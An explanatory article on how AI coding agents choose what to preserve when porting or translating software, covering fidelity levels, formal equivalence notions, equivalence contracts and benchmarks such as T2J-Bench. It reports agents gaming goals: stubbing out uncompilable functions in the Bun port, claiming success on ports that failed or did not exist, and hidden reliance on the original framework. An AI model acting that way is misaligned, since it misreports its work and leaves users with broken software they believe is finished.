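# How AI agents should decide what to preserve when they port, translate or migrate software

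## Why "make it the same" is an incomplete instruction

Porting a program means producing a version of it for another programming language, framework (a ready-made structure that a program's own code plugs into) or platform, such as a different operating system. The new version is called a port, and the existing program is called the reference artifact, or the reference for short. An interface or a body of data can also be a reference. According to *CodeMeepo* (2026), a paper on migration by teams of AI agents, organisations port software when it no longer meets their requirements for security, maintenance or working with other systems.

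Translation means rewriting source code from one programming language into another. Migration usually also includes moving the stored data, changing the machines and choosing the day everyone switches over, though many programmers use the word for a change of language alone. Refactoring stays inside one program. Martin Fowler's *Definition Of Refactoring* (2004) describes it as a change to internal structure that makes software easier to understand and cheaper to modify "without changing its observable behavior". Observable behaviour is whatever a stated observer can detect from outside, such as output, files, errors or timing. It is important to specify the observer. The Code Whisperer, a programming blog, points out that a determined reader can object to Fowler's phrase because almost any non-trivial change risks altering some kind of observable behaviour. A port can replace every line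 of a program, while a refactoring leaves most of them alone.

Coding agents do more and more of this work. A coding agent is a language model with access to files and a command line that repeatedly reads code, writes code, runs the result and reacts to the errors. In *ReCodeAgent* (2026), a research system for translating whole projects, one agent analyses the source, another plans the work function by function, a third translates, and a fourth runs the tests and sends its report back for repairs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends a similar sequence in its guide to large migrations. The agents first write a rulebook that maps constructs in the old language to constructs in the new one, try it on a few files and discard the results. Then they translate everything, compile it, run it and compare its behaviour with the original's.

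AI agents work quickly towards whatever goal they are given. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the language Zig to the language Rust. Porting the original 535,496 lines took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in model usage at list prices; Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. At one stage the goal was to get every package to compile, and the agents began putting stubs, which are empty stand-ins, in place of the functions that would not compile. This met the instruction as worded, and the agents stopped doing it only after Sumner changed the instructions to the reviewing agents.

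### What "the same" can refer to

"Make it the same" leaves open which properties of the reference have to survive. Those properties, and how closely each one must match, make up the fidelity target.

A port can match its reference in behaviour, giving the same results and the same errors for the same input. It can match in appearance, so that the screen or printed page looks the same, or in exact bytes, so that a file comparison finds no difference. It can match in state, which is what the program holds in memory while it runs and leaves on disk for the next run. It can also match in code structure, with the same files, functions and names, so that someone who knew the old code can find their way around the new. A match at one level guarantees little about the others. For example, two data files can hold the same information in different bytes, and two programs can write identical bytes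 using completely different code.

People who ported software with agents in 2026 chose quite different targets. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Andreas Kling (2026) describes moving parts of a browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. From the start, Kling required byte-for-byte identical output, including intermediate products that web users never see, such as the syntax trees (the parser's representation of a program's grammar) and the bytecode (the compact instructions that the engine executes). To achieve this, the Rust code deliberately imitates the way the C++ code allocates registers. Kling concedes that the result is not idiomatic Rust and will need simplifying later.

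Sumner wanted the Rust port to keep the architecture, performance and features of the Zig original, and to look like a mechanical transcription of it, so that his team could go on maintaining the code. Mike Krieger, who co-leads a product group at Anthropic, instead chose to redesign the code when porting an internal tool from Python to TypeScript, but Anthropic reports that he treated any change in behaviour as a bug. All three could fairly have called the result "the same program".

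Anthropic says the main decision to make at the start is whether the new code follows the old structure or gets a fresh design, because the rulebook depends on it. *ReCodeAgent* settles this in its definition of the task, which requires the translation to compile, pass its tests, and have each function be equivalent to its counterpart in the source. A redesign with no matching functions would fail that definition even if it behaved correctly.

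Taking "the same" literally is also a problem because nobody who orders a port wants everything to stay as it was. Sumner ported Bun because he was tired of its crashes and memory leaks. The Rust version fixes 128 bugs that users could reproduce in the last Zig release, and on one benchmark of 2,000 repeated builds its memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. Krieger ported his tool because producing the finished program took about eight minutes per platform; it now takes about two seconds. A user who asks for a port may mention only the change they want.

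### An invoicing script

A small invented case shows how much the request can leave out. A company has a Python script that reads a file of orders and produces invoices. Its owner asks an agent to move it to Rust and make it the same. The script has these seven properties, none of which the owner mentions:

- (a) It rounds totals half to even. A total that lies exactly halfway between two cents goes to the even one, so 10.125 becomes 10.12.
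- (b) It lists customers in the order in which it read them.
- (c) It accepts " 12", with a leading space, as the quantity 12.
- (d) It escapes accented letters in its JSON export (JSON is a text format for passing data between programs), so that é appears in the file as `\u00e9`.
- (e) It prints a summary table with aligned columns.
- (f) It keeps a cache file, which stores results for the next run.
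- (g) It silently drops refund lines. They never reach the invoice, and no message reports it.

A straightforward Rust version can change (a) to (d) without any error message.

Python's documentation says `round()` sends ties to the even choice, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 1.5 becomes 2. Rust's reference page *Function roundf64* says that its `round` sends half-way cases away from zero. If the port multiplies by 100, calls `round` and divides again, the total of 10.125 becomes 10.13 instead of 10.12. The code looks right, and most totals agree because few fall exactly on a tie. Other languages behave as Rust does. A contributor to Python's mailing list rounded 2.5 and got 3 in JavaScript, Ruby, Perl, C++, Java, Go and Rust, while Python 3 gives 2.

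The order of customers changes for a different reason. The script keeps them in a Python dictionary, a lookup table that also preserves the order of insertion. The obvious Rust counterpart is `HashMap`, which doesn't preserve order. According to Rust's source documentation, the table seeds its hashing at random to defend against attackers who choose inputs that would slow it down. The order can therefore differ from one run to the next, and a test with two customers may well pass by luck. The database company Materialize resorted to banning the standard hash tables because of bugs like this, which *Module hash*, the documentation of its internal code, describes as hard to spot.

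The leading space is a slightly different case, because Rust returns an error for it. Rust's *Struct ParseIntError* lists leading or trailing whitespace among the causes of a failed conversion from text to integer, and suggests trimming the text first. But the port might handle the error by skipping the line or substituting zero, either of which takes a few characters of code. An order for twelve items then disappears from the invoice, and the program finishes normally.

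Python's standard JSON module escapes accented letters by default, while `serde_json`, the usual Rust library, writes them as they are. Both files are valid, and any correct JSON reader recovers the same customer name from either. Only code that works on the raw bytes, such as a checksum or an old import program that expects unaccented text, will behave differently.

What to preserve in the table, the cache file and the refunds depends less on the choice of language than on how the owner and other people use the script. A person may read the table, or another script may split it into columns by position. The cache may be disposable, or the old and new versions may have to share it for a month. The missing refund lines are a quirk, meaning behaviour that nobody documented and perhaps nobody intended, but that someone may rely on. Code structure is not on the list because it is invisible from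 outside, but the owner may care about it a lot if she has to maintain the Rust.

### Two ways to get it wrong

An agent that misjudges what to preserve can lose something the user wanted, or work hard to keep something they didn't want.

Bun lost a behavior in its port from Zig to Rust because the two languages treat assertions differently. An assertion is a check that stops the program if an assumption is false. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so any code inside its brackets runs in every build. Rust's `debug_assert!` looks much the same, but the compiler removes the whole expression from release builds, the ones that users receive. One assertion in Bun contained code that registered a file with the hot-reloading system, which updates a web page while a developer edits the code. The Rust release builds no longer registered the file, and hot reloading broke for some projects that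 use the React library. Debug builds worked, so a developer testing one would have seen nothing wrong.

This was one of 19 known regressions in the port, all since fixed, and Sumner traces most of them to code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. Nineteen is few for a million lines of new code, but all of them got past a test suite with more than a million assertions, which the port had passed in full on every platform before Sumner merged it. Krieger had a similar experience on a smaller scale. He compared the old and new tools on seven real-world scenarios until all seven agreed. Claude then wrote a broader set of tests and ran it over four nights, which turned up small faults that the scenarios had missed. *CodeMeepo* calls the worst form of loss a "silently unfinished port", a translation that appears complete but lacks required behaviour.

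Keeping too much can also break things. Bun's Zig code contained an off-by-one error in a list of file names, and the agents copied it into Rust. They also left a placeholder block size of 64 where the Zig code had used up to 2,048. The smaller size let real projects trigger the old error, and Bun crashed. Tests may not catch inherited mistakes, because a tool that generates tests from a running program tends to record what the program does, right or wrong. *CodeMeepo* warns that a defect can enter the specification this way.

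The larger problem is wasted labour. *Patterns of Legacy Displacement* (Cartwright, Horn and Lewis, 2024) draws on about two decades of replacing old systems for large organisations. One fairly typical client had gone through a series of modernisation programmes, each three to five years long, without managing to switch off any of its old systems. Several of these programmes were meant to give the business exactly what it already had, on better technology, which business leaders thought was safer. But working out what the old systems did took a huge effort and pushed the plan towards a single switch-over at the end, and meanwhile the needs of the business changed. Cartwright and colleagues blame leadership and ways of working at least as much as technology, so the case doesn't show how much of the failure came from copying everything.

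*Legacy migration feature parity* (2019), from the consultancy Thoughtworks, calls the wish to reproduce every old feature an antipattern and cites a 2014 Standish Group report that put the share of unused features at 50%. That figure is old and second-hand, and an agent can't use it to tell which features of a particular program to leave out. Fowler's *Strangler Fig* (2024) makes the same complaint, saying that the details of existing behaviour are often hard to work out and that much of that behaviour is "stuff that isn't really wanted".

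Agents have made unwanted features cheaper to copy, although someone still has to test and maintain them afterwards. Anthropic, which sells a tool for this work, estimates that a million-line migration used to cost $3 million to $4 million in engineering over four years and now costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The consultants' remedy of asking users what they need now suits a bank replacing its core systems better than it suits someone who wants one script in Rust by the evening.

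That person still has to decide what to do about the refund lines, which the script drops. If the accounts department issues refunds separately, the script should drop them, and an agent that restores them will credit customers twice. If the omission is a bug, an exact copy will run faster but keep overcharging people.

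## What "equivalent" can mean, and how to state it precisely

Computer scientists have studied for decades when two programs count as the same, largely because of compilers. A compiler translates source code into code that a machine can run, so every run is a small port, and people want to know whether the result still does what the source did. Their definitions differ in what an observer may look at and in whether the match has to hold in both directions, so two programs can be equivalent under one definition but not under another.

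### Four definitions

A trace is the ordered record of a program's interactions with the outside world in one run, such as reading input and printing lines. Two programs are trace equivalent if they have the same set of possible traces.

Observational equivalence, also known as contextual equivalence, applies to pieces of programs. Two pieces M and N are equivalent if every surrounding program behaves the same with M in it as with N in it. These two Python functions both return a sorted list:

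```python
def f(xs):
    return sorted(xs)

def g(xs):
    xs.sort()
    return xs
```

The programs `print(f([3, 1, 2]))` and `print(g([3, 1, 2]))` both print `[1, 2, 3]`, so they are trace equivalent. But `f` makes a sorted copy, while `g` sorts the caller's list in place. If a program passes in that list as `a` and then prints `a`, it prints `[3, 1, 2]` with `f` and `[1, 2, 3]` with `g`, so the functions are not contextually equivalent. This matters when an agent ports a library, because the agent can't see all the programs that will call it. For a script that runs on its own, comparing traces is enough.

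Bisimulation also takes into account the choices that remain open after each step. It pairs the states of one program with states of the other. Whenever either program can take a step from its state, the other must be able to take the same kind of step from the paired state, and the two new states must also form a pair. Suppose program A accepts either "print" or "export" after the user opens a file. Program B picks one of the two at random when the file opens and accepts only that one. Both programs have the traces open-print and open-export, so they are trace equivalent. They are not bisimilar, because A can always export after opening a file and B sometimes can't. A user would notice this quickly, but someone comparing logs of completed sessions might not.

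Refinement is weaker than trace equivalence. Every behaviour of the port must be a possible behaviour of the reference, but the port need not have all of them. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, writes this as C ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B, which means that if the compiled code C can show behaviour B, then the source program S can too. In C, the expression `f() + g()` may call the two functions in either order. If `f` prints "a" and `g` prints "b", the program may print "ab" or "ba". A Rust port always prints "ab", so it refines the C program but is not trace equivalent to it.

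(Leroy uses the word bisimulation for the requirement that both programs have exactly the same set of behaviours, which amounts to trace equivalence. Anyone comparing papers on this subject has to check the definitions.)

### Why refinement runs one way

*Denotation-based Compositional Compiler Verification* (2024) describes refinement as set inclusion, where the new program may have fewer behaviours than the original but no extra ones. Whether refinement holds can therefore depend on which program is the original. The Python invoicing script has one possible order of customers for each input. A Rust port that uses `HashMap` has many, which adds behaviours and breaks refinement. A port from a Rust `HashMap` to a Python dictionary would satisfy refinement, because the Python order is one of those the Rust program already allows.

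The opposite requirement, that the port can do everything the reference can do, is called forward simulation. Leroy notes that it is generally easier to prove but less informative, because the port may have further, unwanted behaviours. The exception is a deterministic port, which has only one behaviour for a given input, so if that behaviour matches the reference, the port can have no unwanted ones for that input. A test that runs the port once and compares its output with the reference's has the same weakness. One matching run is enough to establish equivalence for that input if the port is deterministic, but it shows very little if the order of customers changes from run to run.

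Refinement suits languages with undefined behaviour, meaning behaviour for which the language standard sets no requirement. In C, dividing an integer by zero and reading past the end of an array are both undefined. Leroy gives the example of a program that divides by zero and never uses the result. A compiler that removes the unused division produces a program that no longer crashes, and plain refinement would forbid this improvement. Leroy therefore requires refinement only for safe programs, those that cannot run into undefined behaviour. For all other programs, according to *A Higher-Order Abstract Syntax Approach to the Verified Compilation of Functional Programs* (2017), the compiler may produce any target program.

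That is a large exemption, since a program may misbehave on only one rare input. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) describes a stronger rule, which the developers of the C compiler CompCert have used since 2010. The compiled program must match the source up to the point where the source reaches undefined behaviour. If a C program prints three invoices correctly and then reads past the end of an array, the compiled version must still print those three invoices, but it may do anything after that.

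A port from C to Rust needs this latitude. Safe Rust stops the program when it tries to read past the end of an array, while the C original carries on with whatever is in memory. No port could reliably reproduce that, and few users would want it to. But users run a compiled program on a particular machine, and its behaviour depends on more than the language standard. Suppose an overflowing counter has wrapped round to the same number for twenty years, and another system depends on that number. A port that stops with an error is a valid refinement of the C source, but it breaks the other system. An agent porting C therefore has to decide whether its reference is the source code as the standard defines it or the compiled program as it runs.

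### Looser relations, and a trap

Sometimes even refinement is stricter than the user needs. Leroy imagines a program with the specification "print a prime number". The source prints 7 and the compiled code prints 11. The compiled code meets the specification but is not a refinement, since the source never prints 11. The owner of a script that hands out unused customer numbers may care only that each number is unused. The drawback, which Leroy also mentions, is that a proof that the code meets its specification may have to be redone if the specification changes.

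Abate and colleagues define a relation, written ~, that specifies which source and target traces count as matching when the two languages' traces cannot be identical. A compiler is correct if, for every trace t that the compiled program can produce, the source program can produce some trace s with s ~ t. For example, the proof for CakeML, another verified compiler, allows the compiled program to run out of memory, an event that doesn't exist in the source language, and requires the two traces to agree only up to that point. The relation can also match numbers that the two languages represent differently, or a single source output with several target outputs.

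The relation has to be one that a compiler could fail to satisfy, though. If it matches every source trace with every target trace, then every compiler is correct. Abate and colleagues give a less obvious example that is just as empty, in which s and t match whenever some program can produce s and its compiled version can produce t. An agent can do much the same thing by accident if it runs the port, finds twelve differences and lists all twelve as "expected differences", since the port will then pass. The agent needs a reason for each entry other than that the port behaves that way.

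### What a proof can cover

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. For any program P and any input, we can write one program that runs P on that input, discards the output and prints "done", and another that just prints "done". The two are equivalent if and only if P finishes on that input. A general equivalence checker could therefore determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, extends the result to every property of what programs do that holds for some programs and not for others.

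The theorem concerns methods that work for all programs, so people can still prove that two particular programs are equivalent. A computer can also check bisimilarity efficiently when both systems have finitely many states. Compiler researchers have found two main ways to get useful guarantees despite the limit.

Translation validation checks each translation after it is made. A separate program, the validator, compares the source with the result and returns "true" only if it can establish that they match. Otherwise, Leroy writes, it should return "false". A "false" may therefore mean that the translation is wrong, or that it is correct but the validator couldn't establish that.

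A verified compiler has been proved in advance to preserve the meaning of the source program whenever it produces code without reporting an error. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejects every program also satisfies this definition. Leroy also shows that an unverified compiler gives an equally strong guarantee if every result must pass a validator that has been proved correct. This approach suits an agent better, because the validator has to examine only the finished port, while proving in advance that a language model will translate every program correctly looks hopeless.

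CompCert, which Leroy and others developed, is the best-known verified compiler. It translates almost all of C into machine code for several processors. According to the CompCert manual, its central theorem is that the compiled code's behaviour "improves on" one of the behaviours that the source allows. The proof has 15 parts, one for each compiler pass, and a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs) checked them all. In March 2026 the CompCert project reported that the compiler had qualified for use on an avionics computer of the ATR 42/72 aircraft.

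About 10% of CompCert's algorithms are outside its proof, including those for assembling and linking. According to the manual, some stages, such as preprocessing, have no mathematical specification, so nobody can state a theorem about them. Many web frameworks that agents port between probably lack one too. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux, 2022) goes through the places where errors could still lead to incorrect code. In practice, CompCert's record is good. In a study cited in the manual, Yang and colleagues tested many compilers on randomly generated C programs and reported more than 325 bugs. By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing, they had found no case where CompCert's development version produced wrong code.

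The guarantee covers only certain observations. CompCert's *Context and motivations* lists them: whether and how the program terminates, its calls to the standard library's input and output functions, and its reads and writes of global "volatile" variables, which may correspond to hardware devices. Execution time and memory consumption are not on the list, so Bun's large drop in memory use would not count as a change in behaviour. CompCert's event definitions, in a copy at IRISA, a French research institute, also exclude memory states and most pointer values because compilation does not preserve them literally.

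### The parts of an equivalence contract

Most ports will never come with a proof. What an agent can do is write the fidelity target in a form that somebody can test, known as an equivalence contract. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *T2J-BENCH*, use such a contract to grade coding agents that convert machine-learning programs from one framework to another. It has five parts. With R for the reference and P for the port, it comes to this:

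A(P) = 1, and dₖ(Oₖ(R, x), Oₖ(P, x)) ≤ εₖ for every probe x and every artifact k

- A is the admissibility check, a set of yes-or-no conditions that the port must meet before anyone compares results. The program must load, for instance, and its parameters must have the right names and shapes.
- x is a probe, an input or situation in which both programs run. In machine learning this may be a fixed batch of data or a few steps of training.
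- Oₖ(R, x) is an observed artifact, something a tester records when R runs on x. It may be an output file, an error message or a set of numbers from inside the program.
- dₖ is the distance measure, a rule that turns two artifacts into a number for how far apart they are. For two lists of numbers it could be the largest difference between corresponding entries.
- εₖ is the tolerance, the largest distance that still counts as a match.

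The port may differ from the reference in any way that no probe triggers and no artifact records. If the probes included every possible input and the artifact was the complete trace, with a tolerance of zero, the contract would require trace equivalence, at least for deterministic programs. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for trace equivalence. Using a finite set of probes and limiting the time for each run makes a test possible, but the result holds only for those probes. The contract can require refinement instead if the distance measure returns zero whenever the port's output is one that the reference allows.

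The levels of fidelity that people usually have in mind are different settings of the same contract:

| Kind of fidelity | Observed artifact | Distance | Usual tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Results, errors and the contents of files after parsing | Number of fields that differ | Zero, with a small allowance for some decimals |
| Visual | Screenshots at a fixed window size | Share of pixels that differ | Small |
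| Bitwise | The raw bytes of each output file | Number of bytes that differ | Zero |
| Internal state | Values in memory at agreed points in the run | Largest difference between corresponding values | Zero or small |

Matching internal state or exact bytes does not guarantee every other kind of equivalence in this table. Two programs can hold the same names in memory and write different bytes, as with the é in the invoicing script's JSON export, and two programs with different internal state can write the same bytes. Identical HTML files can look different on two computers if one lacks a font, and image files with different compression can look the same on screen. A user who needs both identical bytes and matching internal state has to ask for both, as Kling did for the Ladybird port.

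Some benchmarks check a port's internal structure as well as its behaviour, which can penalise a port that behaves correctly. In an October 2026 revision of their benchmark, Feng and colleagues use seven levels of checks, running from structure, through single modules and complete calculations, to the behaviour of a fully trained model on unseen data. The lowest level requires the port to mirror the original's layout of files and interfaces, so a clean redesign would lose marks there however well it behaved, as it would under *ReCodeAgent*'s definition. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, includes a port from JAX to PyTorch and compares the two programs layer by layer as well as on their final output. Comparing layers helps to locate a mistake, but a port that merged two layers into one could fail while computing the right answer.

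### What happened when agents worked to a fixed contract

PyTorch and JAX are libraries for building neural networks. PyTorch code typically runs one operation at a time on objects that store and update their own state. JAX works best with pure functions, which receive all their data as arguments and change nothing outside themselves. Translating line by line from one to the other therefore tends to fail. The first version of T2J-Bench, from May 2026, has 45 PyTorch-to-JAX conversion tasks, covering 15 model families with three training methods each.

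Feng and colleagues graded each port in three stages. The Spec stage checked whether the port loaded with real settings and whether its parameters and data had the right structure. The Numeric stage compared the results of single calculations, such as the model's raw scores for each possible next word and the loss, a measure of its error. The Behavioural stage ran a few training steps and, for one of the training methods, had the model generate text.

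Agents made 355 attempts. In a single attempt, the best configurations passed all three stages on about 12 or 13 of the 45 tasks (26.7 to 28.9%). With three attempts at each task, the figure rose to between 42.2 and 46.7%. The agents ran on models such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

The share of attempts that the agents reported as successful was 66.6 to 97.8 percentage points higher than the share that passed, depending on the agent. In one case the agent finished normally with the message "DPO trainer end-to-end OK", but the grading program found no converted program at all. Other failures were harder to see. One port returned a loss of 0.245 where the original returned 12.49, because it had replaced the model's ordinary loss with the loss specific to the training method. The program has to compute both losses, and a test that checked only for a finite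 loss would have passed. Many agents were probably checking whether the port ran to the end, which is a much weaker contract than the one Feng and colleagues applied.

The October revision adds 18 programs that serve a trained model to users, bringing the total to 63 tasks. It also replaces the tolerances with a score between 0 and 1 for each comparison, because correct programs in the two frameworks add numbers in different orders, so their results differ slightly. The best of twenty standard configurations, which used the newer Opus 5, scored 0.676 overall, with 0.927 on structure, 0.670 on single calculations and 0.741 on behaviour. The benchmark's own JAX solution scored 0.980 but passed every check strictly on only 52 of the 63 tasks.

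A second round of work did not reliably improve the ports. The best configuration's score fell to 0.628, and 22 of its 63 ports got worse. Feng and colleagues then built TwinHarness, in which the agent runs the original PyTorch program alongside the port and compares the two as it works. With it, only 2 of the 63 ports got worse in the second round, and the best score rose to 0.723. Tests that an agent writes by looking only at the port can contain the same misunderstanding as the port, whereas running the original gives the agent an independent reference.

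### Who chose the contract

The two versions of T2J-Bench differ on whether a JAX port may still run PyTorch, which is a more basic question than tolerances. The May version instructed agents to put a JAX wrapper around the original PyTorch model, and for one group of tasks it added: "Do not rewrite the model in native JAX/Flax." A port could therefore pass while PyTorch still did the calculations. The October version grades each port on a machine where PyTorch is not installed, and Feng and colleagues now describe hidden use of PyTorch as a way of faking equivalence.

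Either contract could be right, depending on what the team needs. A team that only needs to call an old model from new JAX code may be happy with a wrapper, which is quicker to make and less likely to change the numbers. The same wrapper would be useless to a team that wants to stop maintaining PyTorch, yet both teams might ask for the model "in JAX". The pass rates from May indicate how well agents meet a demanding contract that someone else has written, but they don't show whether an agent would have chosen the right contract.

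The benchmark also gave agents more help than most users do. Feng and colleagues describe how one AI agent studied the grading program and kept revising the instructions until another agent could pass by following them. The final instructions even specified which integer type to use for certain data. The agents in the May tests had these requirements in writing and still failed most of the time. An agent told only to "convert this to JAX" has to work out the requirements first.

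The designers also made different choices about how to treat a port that is correct but slow. CompCert's theorem does not cover speed. In the October version of T2J-Bench, a full training run that exceeds a time limit scores zero on the affected checks, just as a wrong one does. *SWE-Marathon* requires correct results first and then multiplies the score by exp(1 − t/b), where t is the port's response time and b is that of a baseline. The multiplier is 1 for a port as fast as the baseline, about 1.65 for one that takes half as long, and about 0.37 for one that takes twice as long.

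### A contract for the invoicing script

For the invoicing script, an agent could write the following contract for the rounding of totals and the order of customers:

| Part | Rounding of totals | Order of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Admissibility | The port runs on a machine without Python | The port runs on a machine without Python |
| Probes | Orders with totals of 10.125, 10.375, 10.625 and 2.675, and last year's order files | One file with 20 customers, not in alphabetical order, run ten times |
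| Observed artifact | The total on each invoice | The list of customer names in the output |
| Distance | Largest difference in cents | Number of positions where the names differ |
| Tolerance | 0 | 0 |

The admissibility check excludes a Rust program that simply starts the old Python script, which would otherwise match it on every probe.

The choice of totals matters more than their number. A total of 10.375 becomes 10.38 whether the program rounds ties to the even cent or away from zero, so it can't be used to tell the two rules apart, but 10.125 and 10.625 can. Computers store the last total, 2.675, as a number slightly below 2.675, so Python rounds it to 2.67. Rust code that first multiplies by 100 gets exactly 267.5, because the multiplication itself rounds, and ends up with 2.68 even if it uses a function that rounds ties to even.

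The customers must not be in alphabetical order because a common replacement for `HashMap` in Rust keeps its entries sorted. With an alphabetical file, a port that sorted the customers would appear to preserve their original order. The ten runs are there to catch an order that changes between runs.

The owner might not care about the order. If so, the agent should sort both lists of names before comparing them, and the `HashMap` version would pass. She might also accept totals that are a cent off, though her accountant probably wouldn't. She has said only that the new script should be the same, so both zeros in the last row are still the agent's guess.

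## Inferring the target from the request and its setting

Before reading any code, an agent can estimate which differences from the original the owner will accept, rather than assume she will accept none. The evidence includes the wording of her request, the reason she probably gave for it, and the folders, schedules and bug reports around the script, though all of it can be misleading.

### The words of the request

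The first clue an agent sees about what to preserve is the verb in the request. "Port", "translate" and "convert" suggest that results should stay the same, and often that someone who knew the old code should recognise the new. "Modernise" suggests code that a Rust programmer would write today, so the old file layout and function names can probably go. "Redesign" gives more freedom, but usually only over something in particular, so what the user wants redesigned is better evidence than the verb. The owner of the invoicing script might want a new look for the invoice, new code behind it or a new way of entering orders, but she wants the same totals in every case.

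People also use words like "redesign" and "convert" loosely. Krieger's redesign, for instance, allowed no change in behaviour. Someone who isn't a programmer may say "convert" because that is the word they use for files. "Exactly the same" may mean identical bytes, or only that the person isn't asking for new features.

When a user asks an agent to port a Python script to Rust, the reason she gives mostly identifies what should change. If the script is too slow, she wants the port to run faster. If nobody at the company can read Python any more, clear Rust matters more than matching the script's structure. If the company is removing Python from its servers, the port can't call the old script.

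An agent can easily read too much into the reason for a request. An owner who complains that a program is slow hasn't agreed to lose its summary table to save formatting time. The person giving the reason also may not use the program. For example, a manager who wants to replace Python may never have seen the table that a clerk checks every morning.

### Who or what uses the output

The best evidence of which kind of fidelity matters is who uses the output, because the users are the observers in "observable behaviour". A clerk reading the table on a screen needs the columns to line up and won't notice a trailing space, but a program that cuts each line at the thirtieth character depends on the exact widths. For the JSON export, the agent needs to know whether any program reads the raw bytes. An agent can look for these users by searching other scripts for the name of the output file, reading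 the list of scheduled jobs and checking who has access to the folder.

The search covers only what the agent can reach, so it can miss someone who emails the export to a tax adviser once a year. It can also find a job that still runs every night to produce a report nobody has opened since 2021.

### Updating a probability

Suppose the agent wants to know whether the JSON export must stay byte-identical. It starts with a probability of 0.3 that it must. Then it finds a scheduled job that compares export files. It estimates that it would find such a job with probability 0.6 if identical bytes matter, and with probability 0.1 if they don't. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

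P(identity matters | job found) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

In a hypothetical set of 100 scripts like this one, 30 need identical bytes, and 18 of those have a comparison job. Of the 70 that don't need identical bytes, 7 have a comparison job. The agent has found such a job, so its script is one of these 25, of which 18 need identical bytes.

The 0.1 allows for jobs that seem to need identical bytes but don't. For example, a job might compare today's export with yesterday's to find new customers. A port that stopped escaping accented letters would set off a false alarm only on the day of the switch. The agent should therefore read the job's code. If the job turns out to parse both files before comparing them, the agent might put the probability of that at 0.05 if identical bytes matter and 0.5 if they don't. The probability that identical bytes matter then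 falls from 0.72 to 0.20.

An agent can easily count the same evidence twice. If the project's README mentions the comparison job and the agent treats that mention as new evidence with the same likelihoods, the probability rises from 0.72 to 0.94, even though the README only repeats what the agent already knew.

All these numbers are invented, but real ones could come from records of earlier ports. A company that had moved 50 scripts could count how many needed identical exports, and how many of those had a comparison job. An agent with one script and no such records is guessing, and so is a language model that produces a probability on request, unless someone has checked its past estimates against what happened. The result also changes a lot with the guesses. If 30% of the scripts that don't need identical bytes had a comparison job, instead of 10%, the answer would be 0.46 instead of 0.72.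 Writing the numbers down at least shows which guess matters most. What the agent should do at 0.72 depends on how much harm each mistake would do and how much trouble it would be to ask.

### Instruction files

Many projects contain a file of standing rules for coding agents, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (Dong, Sampath and colleagues, 2025) analysed 91 sets of these rules, each from a different project at one global technology company. The researchers read 15 files by hand and sorted the rules into 15 kinds of behaviour under four headings: following standards, ensuring code quality, solving problems effectively and collaborating with the user. A language model then labelled the remaining files. In a check on five of them, 94.4% of its labels were correct, and it found 91.2% of the labels it should have.

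For a port, these files are good evidence about code structure and style, since they specify things like folder layout, naming and which existing helper functions to reuse, but they are poor evidence about behaviour. Dong and colleagues found that engineers treat working code as a baseline and often don't mention it. An agent that finds forty rules about naming and none about rounding shouldn't conclude that the owner cares more about naming than rounding.

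The rules also conflict. Some engineers told the agent to do only what the request said. Others wanted it to infer their intent from the context, especially when little was at stake, for example by using a test's name to work out what the test should check. One rule required the agent to offer two to four suggested answers whenever it asked a question, but not to ask if its tools could find the answer. Some files included the "Boy Scout Rule" (leave code cleaner than you found it), while others required the smallest possible change. An agent that found odd rounding behavior in the old script would act differently depending on which of these rules it was given.

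Most such rules are meant for everyday edits to an existing program, not for ports. One rule in the study was to follow the style of the surrounding code over general style guides. A port from Python to Rust starts with no surrounding Rust, and an agent that imitates the Python will produce Rust that looks like Python. Sumner wanted that sort of transcription for Bun, but someone who asked for a modernisation probably wouldn't.

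Dong and colleagues also studied requests to an agent that builds quick prototypes, and concluded that expectations change with the type of work. If the invoicing script began as a prototype and now bills real customers, its instruction file may still contain rules written for the prototype.

### Documentation and issue history

Documentation can settle a question that the code leaves open. A sentence in the README such as "refunds go through the ledger" would explain why the script drops refund lines, but that sentence might be six years old. Documentation records what someone intended or believed when they wrote it, and the program may have changed since.

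*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoNorm, a system that collects a project's rules, or "norms", from its contribution guides, configuration files and code before an agent starts work. Each norm specifies the required behaviour, the files it applies to, the condition that triggers it and any exceptions.

One case resembles the losses that happen in ports. Tiktoken is a library that splits text into the units that language models process. Its existing code catches an error caused by certain malformed characters, repairs the text and tries again, and a comment explains why. An agent added a way to encode text in chunks but left out the repair, and the new code passed all 18 tests.

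RepoNorm also infers unwritten norms, and it looks for counterexamples before accepting them. In Jinja, a library for filling in text templates, it found that two functions, `first` and `random`, return a special "undefined" value when they receive an empty list. It proposed that every function that reduces a list to one value does the same, and checked the other functions in the file. `last`, `min` and `max` do, but `sum` normally returns zero and `join` returns an empty string. RepoNorm narrowed the norm to functions that pick one element from the list. It also found that `min` and `max` share a helper function, so their matching behaviour isn't independent evidence. An agent that had generalised from `first` and `random` alone might have given a customer with no orders an undefined total instead of zero.

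He and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra assess 300 of the norms that RepoNorm had accepted, and it rated 258 (86%) correct in every detail. Two human reviewers checked a smaller sample, and when they agreed with each other, their verdict matched the model's about 90% of the time. However, the accepted norms fully covered only 35 of 160 norms that He and colleagues had compiled for comparison. When a second model reviewed the uncertain candidates and accepted more of them, full coverage rose to 84 of 160 and precision fell to 75%. A failure by such a tool to find a norm about the JSON export is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

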